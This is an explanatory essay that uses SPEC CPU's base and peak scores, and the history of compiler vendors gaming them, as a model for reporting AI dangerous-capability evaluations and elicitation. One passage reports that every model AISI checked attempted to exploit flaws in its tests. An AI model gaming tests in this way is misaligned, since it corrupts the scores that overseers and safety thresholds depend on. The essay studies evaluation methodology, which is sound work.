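# SPEC CPU's base and peak scores as a model for reporting dangerous-capability evaluations of AI

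## Why one score cannot show both comparison and capability

SPEC CPU is a collection of benchmark programs that measure how fast a computer does heavy calculation. It is published by the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit founded in 1988 whose members include hardware and software vendors, universities and researchers. The current version, released on 5 May 2026, contains 52 benchmarks, including a Python interpreter, a chess engine and a model of the Sun's magnetic field. SPEC (2026) presents it as a key tool for people buying servers. The committee responsible for it includes AMD, Arm, Intel and NVIDIA, which compete for those buyers.

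SPEC publishes a base score for each machine, measured with the programs prepared in a standard way, and often a peak score, measured with the programs tuned. Similarly, when people test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping with biological weapons, the results depend on how hard the testers work to draw those abilities out. A setup that allows a fair comparison between models rarely gets the most out of any of them.

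### How SPEC turns running times into two scores

SPEC distributes its benchmarks as source code, which a compiler must translate into machine instructions before a processor can run it. A compiler can correctly translate the same program in many ways, and some of the results run much faster than others. SPEC says it leaves this step to the tester because people want to compare new hardware, operating systems and compilers, and source code lets them test a wider range of systems than a ready-compiled program would. As a result, the tester's choices affect the score. SPEC calls any such choice a flag. Most flags are compiler options, such as `-O3`, which switches on aggressive optimisation, but the definition in SPEC's run rules also includes environment variables and choices made when installing the software.

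Changing only the compiler can have a large effect on scores. The hardware-review site ServeTheHome built the benchmarks with an older and a newer version of the free LLVM compiler and ran both builds on the same three machines (*The Case For Compilers*, May 2026). With all cores busy, the newer compiler raised the overall score on the integer programs by 4.0 to 6.5 per cent. Most individual programs' scores barely changed, but one program, which runs queries on encrypted data, gained 63 per cent on the Intel machine and 129 per cent on the NVIDIA one. Under SPEC's rules, these results are unofficial estimates.

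So SPEC had to decide which compiler settings to allow, and it chose two sets of rules. For a base score, the tester follows the stricter rules and builds every program of a given language in a suite with the same settings. For the optional peak score, the tester may choose settings separately for each program.

SPEC calculates base and peak scores the same way. It timed each program on a reference machine, an old Lenovo server, and a program's score is the reference time divided by the time on the machine under test. The reference machine took 37,556 seconds to run one program that plays Othello, so a system that finishes in 2,956.313 seconds scores 37,556 / 2,956.313 = 12.70. When the tester runs many copies of a program at once to measure throughput, SPEC multiplies the ratio by the number of copies. The overall score is the geometric mean of the program scores, which is the *n*th root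 of the product of all *n* scores.

In July, SPEC (2026) published a result for a two-processor Intel server made by IEIT Systems. The server ran 344 copies of each program. In base, the Python interpreter took 192 seconds, against roughly 480 on the reference machine, which gives a score of about 344 × 480 / 192 = 860 (the published figure is 859). With peak tuning, the time fell to 156 seconds and the score rose to 1,050. The tester did no separate tuning for a second program, which checks C++ code for errors, and used its base result as its peak result. If these two programs were the whole suite, the scores would be as follows.

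| | Base | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Python interpreter | 859 | 1,050 |
| C++ code checker | 649 | 649 |
| Geometric mean | √(859 × 649) ≈ 747 | √(1,050 × 649) ≈ 825 |

Across all fourteen programs in the real suite, the server scored 735 in base and 769 in peak. The gap is smaller because tuning helped most of the other programs less than it helped Python, and it didn't help five of the fourteen at all.

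Because SPEC's scores are geometric means, the reference times cancel when one machine's score is divided by another's, so the ratio would be the same with any other reference machine. The ratio still reflects differences in tuning. In SPEC's published results, a server of the same model as the reference machine scores 1.00 in base and 1.05 in peak on the floating-point programs. A reader who compared one vendor's peak with another's base would therefore be comparing tuning effort as well as hardware.

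### Testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that could cause severe harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks models' abilities in areas that include chemistry and biology, cyber attack and autonomous work. In some of its tests, the model must write laboratory protocols or help with a failed experiment. In others, it must break into a simulated computer system on its own.

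A trained model's performance on such tests depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out what it can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists some of the methods: better prompts, access to tools such as a command line, generating several answers and keeping the best, or having instances of the model criticise each other's work. Further training is another method. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the computing power for training.

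Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In a simple scaffold, like the one in *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, the model writes a thought and a command, the software runs the command and returns the output, and the model continues from there.

Evaluators elicit capabilities by trial and error. If an evaluator tries fifty prompts on the same twenty tasks and reports the best result, that result partly reflects luck, because one prompt will happen to suit those tasks. The usual remedy is to tune on a development set and report the score from a held-out test set that played no part in the tuning. SPEC has a similar separation, but it is weaker than in a good AI evaluation. Some peak builds use a trial run to give the compiler data on how a program behaves. SPEC allows only a separate training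 input for that run and excludes the running times on that input from the results. However, the training run and the scored run use the same program, and testers may also pick flags by trying them out on the benchmarks themselves.

These scores matter because of capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer's safety policy or a regulator requires stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In June 2025, as its models approached High for biology, OpenAI announced additional safeguards, testing and security controls. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also tied capability levels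 to required protections, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and that such frameworks have served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

### The same model under two setups

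AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, tested a recent model on a suite of short hacking tasks and varied the number of tokens it could use on each task. A token is a fragment of text, and the token budget limits how much the model can read and write before it has to stop. For each budget, AISI estimated the model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The horizon was around 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and around four hours with 50 million.

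Both figures are correct. The 40-minute figure is the one to use when comparing this model with last year's, which only has a result at 2.5 million tokens. The four-hour figure is a better estimate of what a patient attacker could get out of the model, though the true figure may be higher. AISI points out that if success is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound.

AISI's own work uses scores both to compare models and to estimate their capability. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, models attacked a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. With the budget held at 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 (February 2026). This comparison depends on giving each model the same budget. Raising the budget to 100 million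 tokens brought gains of up to 59 per cent and required no special skill from the operator. The results at 10 million tokens alone would therefore give a sound ranking of the models but too low an estimate of what they could do.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that larger token budgets raised scores by very different amounts on different benchmarks, so a score at a small budget cannot simply be multiplied by a fixed factor to estimate the score at a larger one. The study ran six models through one shared scaffold on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from the customary 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 percentage points on average, plus or minus 11.0. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, an even larger increase in budget added 0.3 points. Gains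 in the compiler example were also uneven, at 22 per cent for the Python interpreter and zero for the code checker. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models tend to reach higher scores at large budgets, so a small fixed budget can hide part of the difference between generations that it was supposed to reveal. They deliberately kept their methods simple and warn that a shared setup does not guarantee full elicitation, even if its results are comparable.

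Settings other than the budget also affect a score. A model that solves a task on one attempt in five scores 20 per cent on a single attempt. With ten independent attempts, its chance of solving the task at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. *CT0* points out that these two types of score cannot share an axis. It also reports a case in which two grading rules gave different scores to the same transcripts from an open model called Kolibri-1. Grading software that accepted the first match for an answer credited the model with 4 successes out of 171, while a rule that looked for a last line beginning "Answer:" found 9. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI performance, concludes that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is a claim about a testing configuration.

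### Scores that are too high and scores that are too low

A processor score that is too high misleads buyers and takes sales from rivals who tested honestly. SPEC notes that vendors use its results widely in marketing, and it expects those results to be meaningful to ordinary customers. Its rules therefore ban "benchmark specials", which are optimisations fitted so narrowly to a benchmark that they would not reasonably help independent real programs. A score that is too low worries SPEC much less, because it mainly hurts the vendor who published it, and that vendor has every reason to tune the system and raise it.

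Dangerous-capability scores can also be too high. A model may pass a difficult task by exploiting a flaw in the test, and AISI reports that every model it has checked for this kind of cheating attempted it. The choice of what to measure can also inflate a score. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for these evaluations, observes that a test of hazardous knowledge alone overstates the risk from a model that knows the facts but refuses to share them. An inflated result can alarm the public, needlessly hold back a useful model, or give a developer an undeserved reputation for being ahead.

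If a score understates a model's capability, the model may cross a threshold without anyone noticing, and the safeguards that depend on the threshold never come into force. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap cuts off the longest and hardest ones first. On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, no model that AISI tested finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. Evaluators cap budgets to keep tests affordable and comparable, but a real attacker has no reason to respect the cap. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), therefore requires elicitation effort to reflect the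 resources of the attackers the developer is worried about.

The incentives also differ. Vendors push their peak scores as far as SPEC's rules permit because higher scores help sell machines, and SPEC wrote those rules to restrain testers who try too hard. A developer whose model is close to a threshold may face delay and expense if the model scores higher, and may avoid both by stopping the test early. Safety evaluators therefore have at least as much reason to worry about testers who do not try hard enough.

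Base would correspond to a fixed-protocol score, which evaluators obtain under elicitation conditions set in advance and held constant. Peak would correspond to a best-effort score, which they obtain after tuning elicitation to the model and the task within a stated budget. The question is whether evaluators of dangerous capabilities should report the two side by side, and how much of what SPEC has learned about keeping both scores trustworthy still applies when nobody fully knows the tested model's abilities.

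## What SPEC's base and peak rules require

SPEC admits that any rule about how to compile the benchmarks will look arbitrary to some users. It intends base to show the performance available to users who care about speed but would rather not tune each program separately. Peak is for users willing to do that tuning.

SPEC applies its rules one suite at a time. The 52 benchmarks of SPEC CPU 2026 form four suites of 12 to 14 programs. The two "speed" suites time one copy of each program, and the two "rate" suites run many copies at once to measure throughput. Each pair has an integer suite, which works mostly with whole numbers, and a floating-point suite, which does more arithmetic with fractions. Every suite has its own base score and optional peak score.

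### Limits on both scores

The tester supplies a machine and a compiler, and lists the chosen compiler flags in a configuration file. SPEC's software then builds the programs, runs them and checks their answers. The tester can run every program three times and report the median time, or run every program twice and report the slower time.

Some rules apply to both base and peak. Testers can't use a flag that names a benchmark's files, variables or routines. The compiler must be a documented and supported product that customers can get within three months of publication. If a tester used a pre-release version and learns that the finished one lowers the overall score by more than 1.75 per cent, the tester must publish a new result. SPEC also bans benchmark specials, and Tom's Hardware reported that it attached a disclaimer on that ground to more than 2,600 results that used an Intel compiler.

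Someone else must also be able to build all the programs, base and peak, with a single command from the tester's configuration file. So if a compiler patch speeds up one C++ program and slows down another, the tester may not build the first with the patch and the second without it, even for peak.

### One set of flags for every program

SPEC's base rules require the same compiler, libraries and flags for every program of a given language in a suite. The flags must be in the same order, which can matter because a later flag may override an earlier one. Flags may differ between languages, so a tester can build all the C++ programs at one optimisation level and all the Fortran programs at another. In the rate suites, the tester must run the same number of copies of every program.

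This makes the choice of base flags a compromise. In a test published on the personal site jia.je, the 2026 integer rate programs got an estimated base score of 2.90 on a desktop Intel chip with the flag `-O3`. A second run added link-time optimisation, in which the compiler looks at the whole program together instead of file by file. The score of a network simulator rose from 3.17 to 3.74, but that of the chess engine fell from 4.12 to 3.60, and the overall estimate rose slightly to 2.97. Both programs are written in C++, so under the base rules a tester must use link-time optimisation for both or neither. In peak, the tester could use it for the simulator and not for the chess engine.

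SPEC also bans some techniques from base, including feedback-directed optimisation, which builds a program twice. The first build contains extra instructions that record how the program behaves, such as which branches it usually takes. The tester runs this version on sample data, and the compiler uses the record to build a second version that favours the common paths. The technique can work very well, but it requires sample data and a more complicated build, and SPEC wants base to represent users who don't want to prepare either.

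Another is the assertion flag, with which a programmer promises the compiler something it could not work out from the source code. The usual example concerns pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses. If two pointers might refer to the same place, a write through one could change what the program reads through the other, which limits how freely the compiler can reorder the work. A programmer can use a flag to promise that this never happens, but if the promise is false, the program may crash or give wrong answers. SPEC excludes such flags from base because it believes nobody should use them on a production program without careful checks. The one exception is that a tester may assert that the source code follows the official language standard, provided that the flag applies to every program in that language and all the answers are still correct.

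SPEC expects base optimisations to be safe, meaning that a vendor would recommend them to ordinary customers who want speed. The compiler must normally implement the language correctly, so a tester can't, for example, turn off exception handling, C++'s standard way of dealing with errors. If an optimisation makes a benchmark produce wrong answers even though the relevant code follows the language standard, SPEC counts that as evidence against the optimisation. However, base optimisations may reorder floating-point sums in ways that are algebraically equivalent but can change the rounding.

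Real programs don't always follow their language's standard. When one of them needs a compiler flag to work correctly as a result, all the base programs in that language may have to be compiled with the same flag. In the IEIT server result from July, every C program in base was compiled with `-fno-strict-aliasing`, which stops the compiler from relying on one of the standard's rules about pointers. At least one of those programs probably needs it.

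### Portability flags

SPEC lets portability flags differ from program to program, even in base, because some programs would be impossible to build if all flags had to be identical. One program may need a flag that identifies the operating system as Linux, and another may need a flag for source code in an old Fortran layout.

The SPEC CPU committee must approve each portability flag, and it normally refuses unless the program won't build and run correctly without the flag. If the flag selects an alternative piece of source code, that code should not affect speed. If the same problem occurs in several places in a language, the tester must solve it the same way in all of them. A tester who argues that a benchmark breaks the language standard must name the source file and line number and cite the relevant part of the standard.

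SPEC's rules are less strict about portability flags that set the sizes of basic data types, such as whether a pointer takes up 32 or 64 bits. Testers needn't prove that each program needs these flags, but in base they must use them consistently for all code in a given language.

### Two base scores can differ by more than base and peak

The rules make base uniform across programs, but each tester still chooses the compiler and the base flags. Two published results from IEIT servers show how much this can matter. Both servers had two Intel Xeon 6787P processors and ran 344 copies of the integer programs. The May result used the free GCC compiler with little more than `-O3` and a flag to target the processor in use, and its base score was 600. The July result used Intel's compiler with a longer list of flags, including ones for link-time optimisation, faster but less exact arithmetic and a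 special memory allocator, and its base score was 735.

The two legal base scores differ by 22.5 per cent. On the July machine, the peak score was only 4.6 per cent higher than the base score. The difference between compilers also varied widely by program. A program that runs queries on encrypted data scored 555 with GCC and 1,000 with Intel's compiler, while a circuit-design program scored 512 and 504. The two servers were different models with different operating systems, so the compilers may not account for all of these differences.

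The runs on jia.je avoid that problem because they all used the same chip. Adding a different memory allocator on top of link-time optimisation raised the estimated base score to 3.17, 9 per cent above the first run. A reader who assumes that base scores are all measured under the same conditions will therefore sometimes mistake a difference in compilers or flags for a difference in hardware.

SPEC has kept this freedom so that people can compare compilers, but it has added a label. Madhav, Lee and colleagues (2026), who developed the new suites, explain in *SPEC CPU* that results now fall into separate categories for vendor compilers and community-supported open-source compilers. The label separates the two IEIT results, but results from two vendors that use their own compilers still fall into the same category.

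### What peak allows

In peak, a tester can choose flags for each program separately and use assertion flags and feedback-directed optimisation. The training runs must use SPEC's training input, but the tester can build and train several times. For floating-point programs, the tester may also replace certain standard mathematical routines with a tuned library.

Peak also lets the tester run a different number of copies for each program, while base requires one number for the whole suite. A program that needs a lot of memory may get more done in total with fewer copies, because they compete less for the processor's cache.

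Every option that base allows is also legal in peak, so a legal base result is also a legal peak result, although the reverse often isn't true. SPEC lets testers publish a base result as the peak result, for one program or for a whole suite. They can decide to do so after seeing both numbers.

### Searching for the best flags

In a note to its rules on benchmark specials, SPEC allows testers to choose compiler flags by trying them out on the benchmarks, a practice it calls flag mining. A compiler may not depend on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark, but SPEC does not count experiments to choose flags as such information.

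This applies to base as well as peak. A base score comes from a single set of flags per language, but that set may be the best one found in a long search over the same programs that produce the score. In the July IEIT result, the base flags set a limit of 1,500 for inlining, in which the compiler copies a function's code into the places that call it. The published result gives the number but not its source, which may be experiments on the benchmarks or Intel's general advice.

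ServeTheHome concludes that compilers have a good deal of room to optimise for SPEC CPU without breaking the rules. Anyone who repeats a build that uses settings found by flag mining should get the same speed on the same programs, but this doesn't show how much of the gain carries over to a buyer's own software. Madhav and colleagues defend the freedom to explore settings by arguing that testers must document what they used. But testers only have to document the final settings, not how many others they tried first.

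### A worked example from 2018

In 2018, SPEC published an integer rate result for a Cisco server with four Intel Xeon Platinum 8170 processors, running 208 copies of each program. The benchmark was SPEC CPU 2017, the previous version, which has ten programs in its integer rate suite. The base score was 486 and the peak score was 520, 7 per cent higher. The table shows the change for each program, calculated from its running time because the published scores are rounded.

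| Program | Base | Peak | Change | Main difference in the peak build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| perlbench | 402 | 480 | +19% | Feedback |
| gcc | 387 | 493 | +27% | Feedback, 32-bit pointers |
| mcf | 568 | 566 | 0% | None |
| omnetpp | 304 | 288 | −5% | Feedback |
| xalancbmk | 427 | 547 | +28% | Feedback, 32-bit pointers |
| x264 | 1,020 | 1,080 | +5% | Assertion flag about pointers |
| deepsjeng | 438 | 434 | −1% | Feedback |
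| leela | 425 | 437 | +3% | Feedback |
| exchange2 | 974 | 974 | 0% | None |
| xz | 347 | 343 | −1% | None |

Nearly all of the gain comes from three programs: perlbench, a Perl interpreter; gcc, a compiler; and xalancbmk, which converts XML documents. Their gains multiply to 1.193 × 1.273 × 1.282 ≈ 1.95. The overall score is the geometric mean of ten programs, so these gains raise it by a factor of the tenth root of 1.95, or about 1.069. Multiplying the base score of 486 by 1.069 gives 519.5, which matches the peak score to within rounding, so the changes in the other seven programs almost cancel out.

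So the 7 per cent describes none of the programs very well. A customer who mainly processes XML might get closer to 28 per cent, and one who simulates computer networks, as omnetpp does, might do better with the base settings.

The six programs that used feedback-directed optimisation ranged from a gain of 28 per cent to a loss of 5 per cent. The largest gains can't all be credited to feedback, because gcc and xalancbmk also switched from 64-bit to 32-bit pointers. Smaller pointers take up less memory, so more of a program's data fits into the processor's fast cache. The gain in perlbench is better evidence for the effect of feedback alone, though that program also had one other small change in its flags.

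Three programs used the same flags in base and peak, and their running times still differed by up to 1 per cent, which gives a rough idea of the variation between runs. The 1 per cent drop in deepsjeng is therefore too small to mean much, but the drop in omnetpp is not. The training input may have led the compiler to favour parts of omnetpp that matter less in the scored run, but the published result doesn't confirm this.

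Under the current rules, the tester could have avoided the loss by using omnetpp's base result in peak. The peak score would then have been about 523.

### Recent results and what equal scores mean

The gain is less concentrated in the July 2026 result for the IEIT server. Feedback-directed optimisation was the main change in all nine programs that had their own peak builds. The Python interpreter, the LLVM compiler and a network simulator gained the most, and their gains, calculated the same way, made up about 71 per cent of the overall improvement. No program got slower, partly because the tester reused the base results for the other five.

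The suite is also larger now, so gains on a few programs raise the overall score less. If three of the fourteen programs made the same gains as the three leading programs in the 2018 result, and the rest stayed the same, the overall score would rise by 4.9 per cent instead of 6.9. Madhav and colleagues mention this as an advantage of a bigger suite, since it reduces the reward for tuning to any one program.

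Most testers don't report a separate peak score. An early list of results from SPEC has 68 entries for the 2026 integer rate suite. The peak score is higher than base in 20 of them and the same in 41, and the other 7 have no peak score.

Equal base and peak scores could mean that tuning does nothing for those machines, but more likely the testers reused their base results. On the integer speed suite, Dell published 8.20 for both base and peak on a server with two AMD EPYC 9965 processors. SPEC also lists an ASUS server with 384 cores of the same processor model that scored 8.46 in base and 8.96 in peak. Tuning evidently can help such machines, at least with ASUS's choice of compiler and flags.

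This makes peak scores awkward to compare. On the integer rate suite, a Dell server and an HPE server, each with two Intel Xeon 6787P processors, had these results:

| | Base | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Dell PowerEdge R770 | 640 | 674 |
| HPE ProLiant DL380 | 647 | 647 |

The Dell server is 4 per cent faster by peak score, but the HPE server is 1 per cent faster by base score. The most likely explanation is that Dell tuned for peak and HPE didn't. A peak score is the best result a tester chose to submit, and SPEC doesn't require testers to put any minimum effort into achieving it.

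### What testers must publish

SPEC requires a base score with every result it publishes on its website, while a peak score is optional. If a result had only a peak score, readers couldn't tell how much of it came from tuning individual programs. A tester who publishes a peak score elsewhere must supply the base score on request.

A published result must contain enough detail for an independent person to reproduce it, including the configuration file, hardware, firmware, software versions and every setting that differs from the default. The tester must also provide a file that explains what each flag does, or SPEC marks the result invalid. SPEC wants these explanations to help a technically minded reader form a first opinion on whether to use the flag, and they must mention any risk to safety or accuracy. For feedback-directed optimisation, the tester must state what kind of information the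 training run collects, such as the paths the program takes or the data values it processes.

The tester is responsible even for settings it didn't choose. SPEC illustrates this with an invented company whose standard installation script makes 278 undocumented changes to a computer, 34 of which no one remembers. Some of the forgotten changes affect performance, and the tester still has to find and document them. The tester in the example gives up and installs the system from scratch.

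### Estimates

SPEC lets people publicly report a number that doesn't meet all the rules if they clearly mark it as an estimate. They must put "est." or "estimated" next to each such number, and a footnote isn't enough. In a graph, the word must be plainly visible.

SPEC allows estimates because chip companies need them. A new processor takes years to design, and its makers predict its scores from simulations long before they have a real one to test. Academic researchers also use experimental compilers or prototype machines that could never meet the rules for an official result. Madhav and colleagues write that the vast majority of users run the benchmarks for internal research and never submit a score.

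SPEC requires a company to publish a base score with any peak score, unless the peak score is an estimate. It doesn't allow estimates of energy use, because chips of the same model vary too much in the power they draw.

### Who checks the results

SPEC CPU has no independent auditor. SPEC states that it assumes the tester is honest, and it relies on other people being able to check the results.

The committee reviews results before SPEC publishes them on its website. The tester's competitors on the committee have the expertise to spot a suspicious flag and a commercial reason to look for one. Testers may skip this review and publish elsewhere, but the same rules apply. Any SPEC member can then ask for the raw file from the run, which contains the results and the full configuration. The tester must make the file available to all interested members within 10 working days, and its contents become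 public once the file is available.

SPEC gives the example of a company that advertises a peak score of 1,000. A rival requests the file and finds that the machine used 50 chips. The rival can then advertise that its own machine scores 999 with only 25. Neither company has broken a rule, and the first company's score stands, but buyers now know that the ​score took 50 chips.

If a tester breaks the rules, SPEC can demand a new test, require a correction or mark the result as non-compliant. It can also act if the tester fails to hand over the file, or if the file shows different performance from what was advertised.

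## How SPEC's two tiers were gamed and repaired

SPEC began with a single tier. Its first suite, released in October 1989, had ten programs and one overall score, the SPECmark, and testers could choose different compiler flags for each program. SPEC added base scores about five years later, after vendors took this tuning so far that ordinary users could no longer learn much from the published numbers. It has since revised the base rules several times. The revisions made per-program tuning visible, but compiler writers also found other ways to raise scores, which a separate base score can't reveal.

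### matrix300

One of the ten programs, matrix300, multiplied large matrices. SPEC included it to test the memory system, because it often needed data that was not in the processor's cache. Vendors then adopted cache blocking, which reorders a calculation so that the program finishes its work on one small block of a matrix before fetching the next. After that, the data was nearly always in the cache.

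A product called KAP, which rewrote Fortran programs before compilation, did this automatically. *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, a September 1992 trade-journal article by Case, reports that KAP could raise matrix300's score by a factor of five or more. The SPECmark was the geometric mean of ten scores, so a fivefold gain on one program multiplied it by the tenth root of 5, an increase of about 17 per cent. The same gain raised the mean of the six floating-point programs, which SPEC made a separate score in December 1991, by about 31 per cent.

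Cache blocking gives correct answers and speeds up many real programs, and Case calls it legitimate. However, matrix300 gained far more from it than most software would, so the overall score exaggerated the technique's value.

Some vendors also tuned specifically for matrix300. The course notes *SPEC Benchmarks* reproduce 1991 results for an IBM workstation, where the tester used special flags only for matrix300 and one other program. The later base rules would have banned those program-specific flags, but they would have let a vendor run KAP on all the Fortran programs in the suite, and matrix300 could still have gained fivefold.

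SPEC responded by changing the programs. It left matrix300 out of the suites it released in January 1992. Matrix300 had also kept its input data in the source code, so an aggressive compiler could work out much of the answer in advance. SPEC made all the new programs read their data from disk. It also increased the number of floating-point programs from six to fourteen, so a fivefold gain on one of them would raise the overall floating-point score by 12 per cent instead of 31.

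Floating-point scores were lower on the new suite than on the old one, by 40 per cent for one IBM workstation and 17 per cent for a Sun workstation. The two suites differed in too many ways to attribute the whole drop to matrix300. Case noted that many vendors kept quoting the 1989 scores because they were usually higher.

### The voluntary base score

Vendors soon tuned their compiler settings for each of the new programs as well. By December 1993, one vendor was setting 18 compiler parameters for a single floating-point program and using a different set of flags for each of the twenty programs in the two suites. SPEC later said its first baseline rules were an attempt to limit the use of "all sorts of esoteric compiler technology" on a benchmark that was supposed to be generally applicable.

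SPEC originally planned to make base scores compulsory. The trade news service Tech Monitor reported, probably around the end of 1993, that SPEC had adopted parts of a proposal from Hewlett-Packard. From the following year, vendors would have to report a base result with every peak result.

SPEC issued the rules in the summer of 1994 but then dropped this requirement, and vendors only had to make base scores available. Andrew Allison's trade newsletter *Benchpress* looked for vendors that had included base scores in their press releases and product material since 1 July and found "None that we have come across", as quoted in a later Tech Monitor article. The article is undated, but it says a first vote on the 1995 suites was expected at the end of that month and final approval in March, which places the article in early 1995 and the newsletter's search in the second half of 1994.

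Some base scores did circulate. *SPECmark table* (DiMarco, 1995), compiled mainly from press releases, vendors' reports and the internet, listed base scores for the 1992 suites in its first table by May 1995. Vendors may have become more willing to publish them by then, or DiMarco may have found them where few buyers looked. Either way, a vendor had little reason to advertise a lower base score beside its peak score while its rivals advertised only peak.

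### eqntott and the compilers built around it

Meanwhile, compiler writers had found another program they could exploit. The integer program eqntott turned Boolean equations into truth tables, and it spent about 80 per cent of its time in one short subroutine that compared two lists of numbers. Doubling the speed of that subroutine alone would cut a 100-second run to 60 seconds.

*An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence* (Weicker, 1995) describes some of the optimisations that compilers applied to eqntott. The program compares lists of numbers that are only 16 bits long, so some compilers loaded two or four numbers at once. Others added a check that moved straight on to the next pair when two numbers were equal. Weicker, who was vice chairman of SPEC's steering committee, thought that loading several numbers at once was legitimate if done properly, but that it helped eqntott more than most other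 programs.

Mashey (1995), in *gcc as benchmark?*, estimated that targeting eqntott raised the overall integer score by 20 per cent or more. That score was the geometric mean of six programs' results, so eqntott must have run about three times as fast (1.2⁶ ≈ 3).

Intel's compiler went further and generated incorrect code. The faulty loop could stop early and still give the right answer on the benchmark's own data, so SPEC's output check did not catch the error. Mashey, one of SPEC's founders, believed that people at Motorola or IBM, which made competing processors, had discovered it.

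He ranked ways of tuning for a benchmark from sensible to dishonest. He approved of using benchmarks to find and fix general weaknesses in a compiler. He was much less happy with optimisations aimed so precisely at a benchmark that they did little for other programs, and he put the eqntott ones in this group. He thought compilers that identified the benchmark itself were worse still. One Fortran compiler searched its input for the name "DONGARRA" and, if it found it, treated the program as the well-known LINPACK benchmark and produced ideal code for it. The worst, in his ranking, were optimisations that gave wrong answers in other programs.

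In the same discussion, Cliff Click disagreed about eqntott. He argued that compilers should load many small numbers at once for programs such as one that filters a large image. But he accepted that compilers generally used the trick only on code that closely matched eqntott's.

SPEC's members could not agree on whether SPEC should rule on particular optimisations. Weicker suggested testing whether an optimisation produces correct code for every program and whether it also works on a program that is almost the same as the benchmark. SPEC left eqntott out of the 1995 suites and reserved the right to remove any program that vendors had compromised.

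SPEC had to repair another of the 1992 integer programs while the suite was still in use. The spreadsheet program sc drew its display with the standard curses library, but in the benchmark its output went to a file. Vendors could therefore raise the score by tuning the library, and Mashey recalled that SPEC had not checked enough of the output. In September 1994, SPEC approved a common version of curses.

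### The four-flag limit

SPEC finally made base compulsory and peak optional in its 1995 suites, and it has kept that arrangement since.

SPEC also limited base to four optimisation flags. SPEC's *What's New for the CPU95 Benchmarks* calls the limit "a known arbitrary cut-off", chosen to discourage long and obscure lists of compiler settings. The same document describes new software that built, ran and scored the programs, so vendors could no longer build a program by hand or pick the best time from many runs.

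SPEC then had to define what counted as one flag. Under the rules in SPEC (1995), `-K inline,unroll,strip_mine` counted as three because it requested three optimisations. Flags for the linker, which joins the compiled pieces of a program, also counted. Portability flags and flags that only suppressed warnings or named a file did not.

SPEC allowed feedback-directed optimisation in base at the time. It needs one flag to collect data from a trial run and another to use the data, but SPEC counted the pair as one. A tester could therefore use feedback and still have three flags left.

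The 2000 suites kept the four-flag limit and still allowed feedback, but the rules for counting flags became longer. The final version, from SPEC (2006), has fourteen sub-clauses under the limit. One of them counts hidden flags. If a system manager had set up `cc` to run `cc -fast -O4 -unroll 8`, the tester had already used three of the four flags.

The rules still let vendors put more into each flag. If a tester used a pre-release compiler with `-fast -architecture_level 3 -unroll 16`, and the vendor planned to make `-fast` include the other two settings in the finished product, SPEC counted this as one flag. Vendors also didn't have to count settings that the compiler's installer applied by default. The limit kept the list of flags short, but it gave vendors a reason to move their tuning into the compiler, where it would be harder for outsiders to see.

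In the 2006 suites, SPEC dropped the limit on flags in base and banned feedback-directed optimisation from it. The 2006 rules mark both changes without giving reasons, but they also describe base differently. In the 2000 rules, base represented the optimisations recommended for a system. From 2006, it represented what a user could get from one set of flags and a single build, without preparing sample data. That description ruled out feedback but allowed a long list of flags.

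As a result, the gap between base and peak means different things in different suites. In the 2000 suites, a tester could use feedback in both scores, so the gap mostly reflected other tuning. Since 2006, any gain from feedback has appeared only in peak.

### The Intel compiler and xalancbmk

In February 2024, SPEC began adding a warning to published CPU 2017 results that used certain versions of Intel's compiler. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reproduces the warning. SPEC had ruled that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up xalancbmk, which converts XML documents. SPEC said the resulting transformation had "narrow applicability" and that it would no longer publish results that used it, but it kept the existing results in its database as a historical record.

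The site first counted more than 2,000 marked results and soon raised the figure to more than 2,500. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* counted more than 2,600. Most of the marked results came from servers with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors.

Tom's Hardware cites an estimate from the news site Phoronix that the optimisation could raise the overall integer score by 9 per cent. If so, xalancbmk itself ran about 2.4 times as fast, because it was one of ten programs in the suite and 1.09¹⁰ ≈ 2.4.

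ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* supports a gain of about this size. It compared an HPE server that used the older compiler with a Dell server that had newer, slightly faster processors and a compiler without the optimisation. The Dell server was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on xalancbmk. The servers differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't give an exact figure, but ServeTheHome also estimated the overall gain at below 10 per cent.

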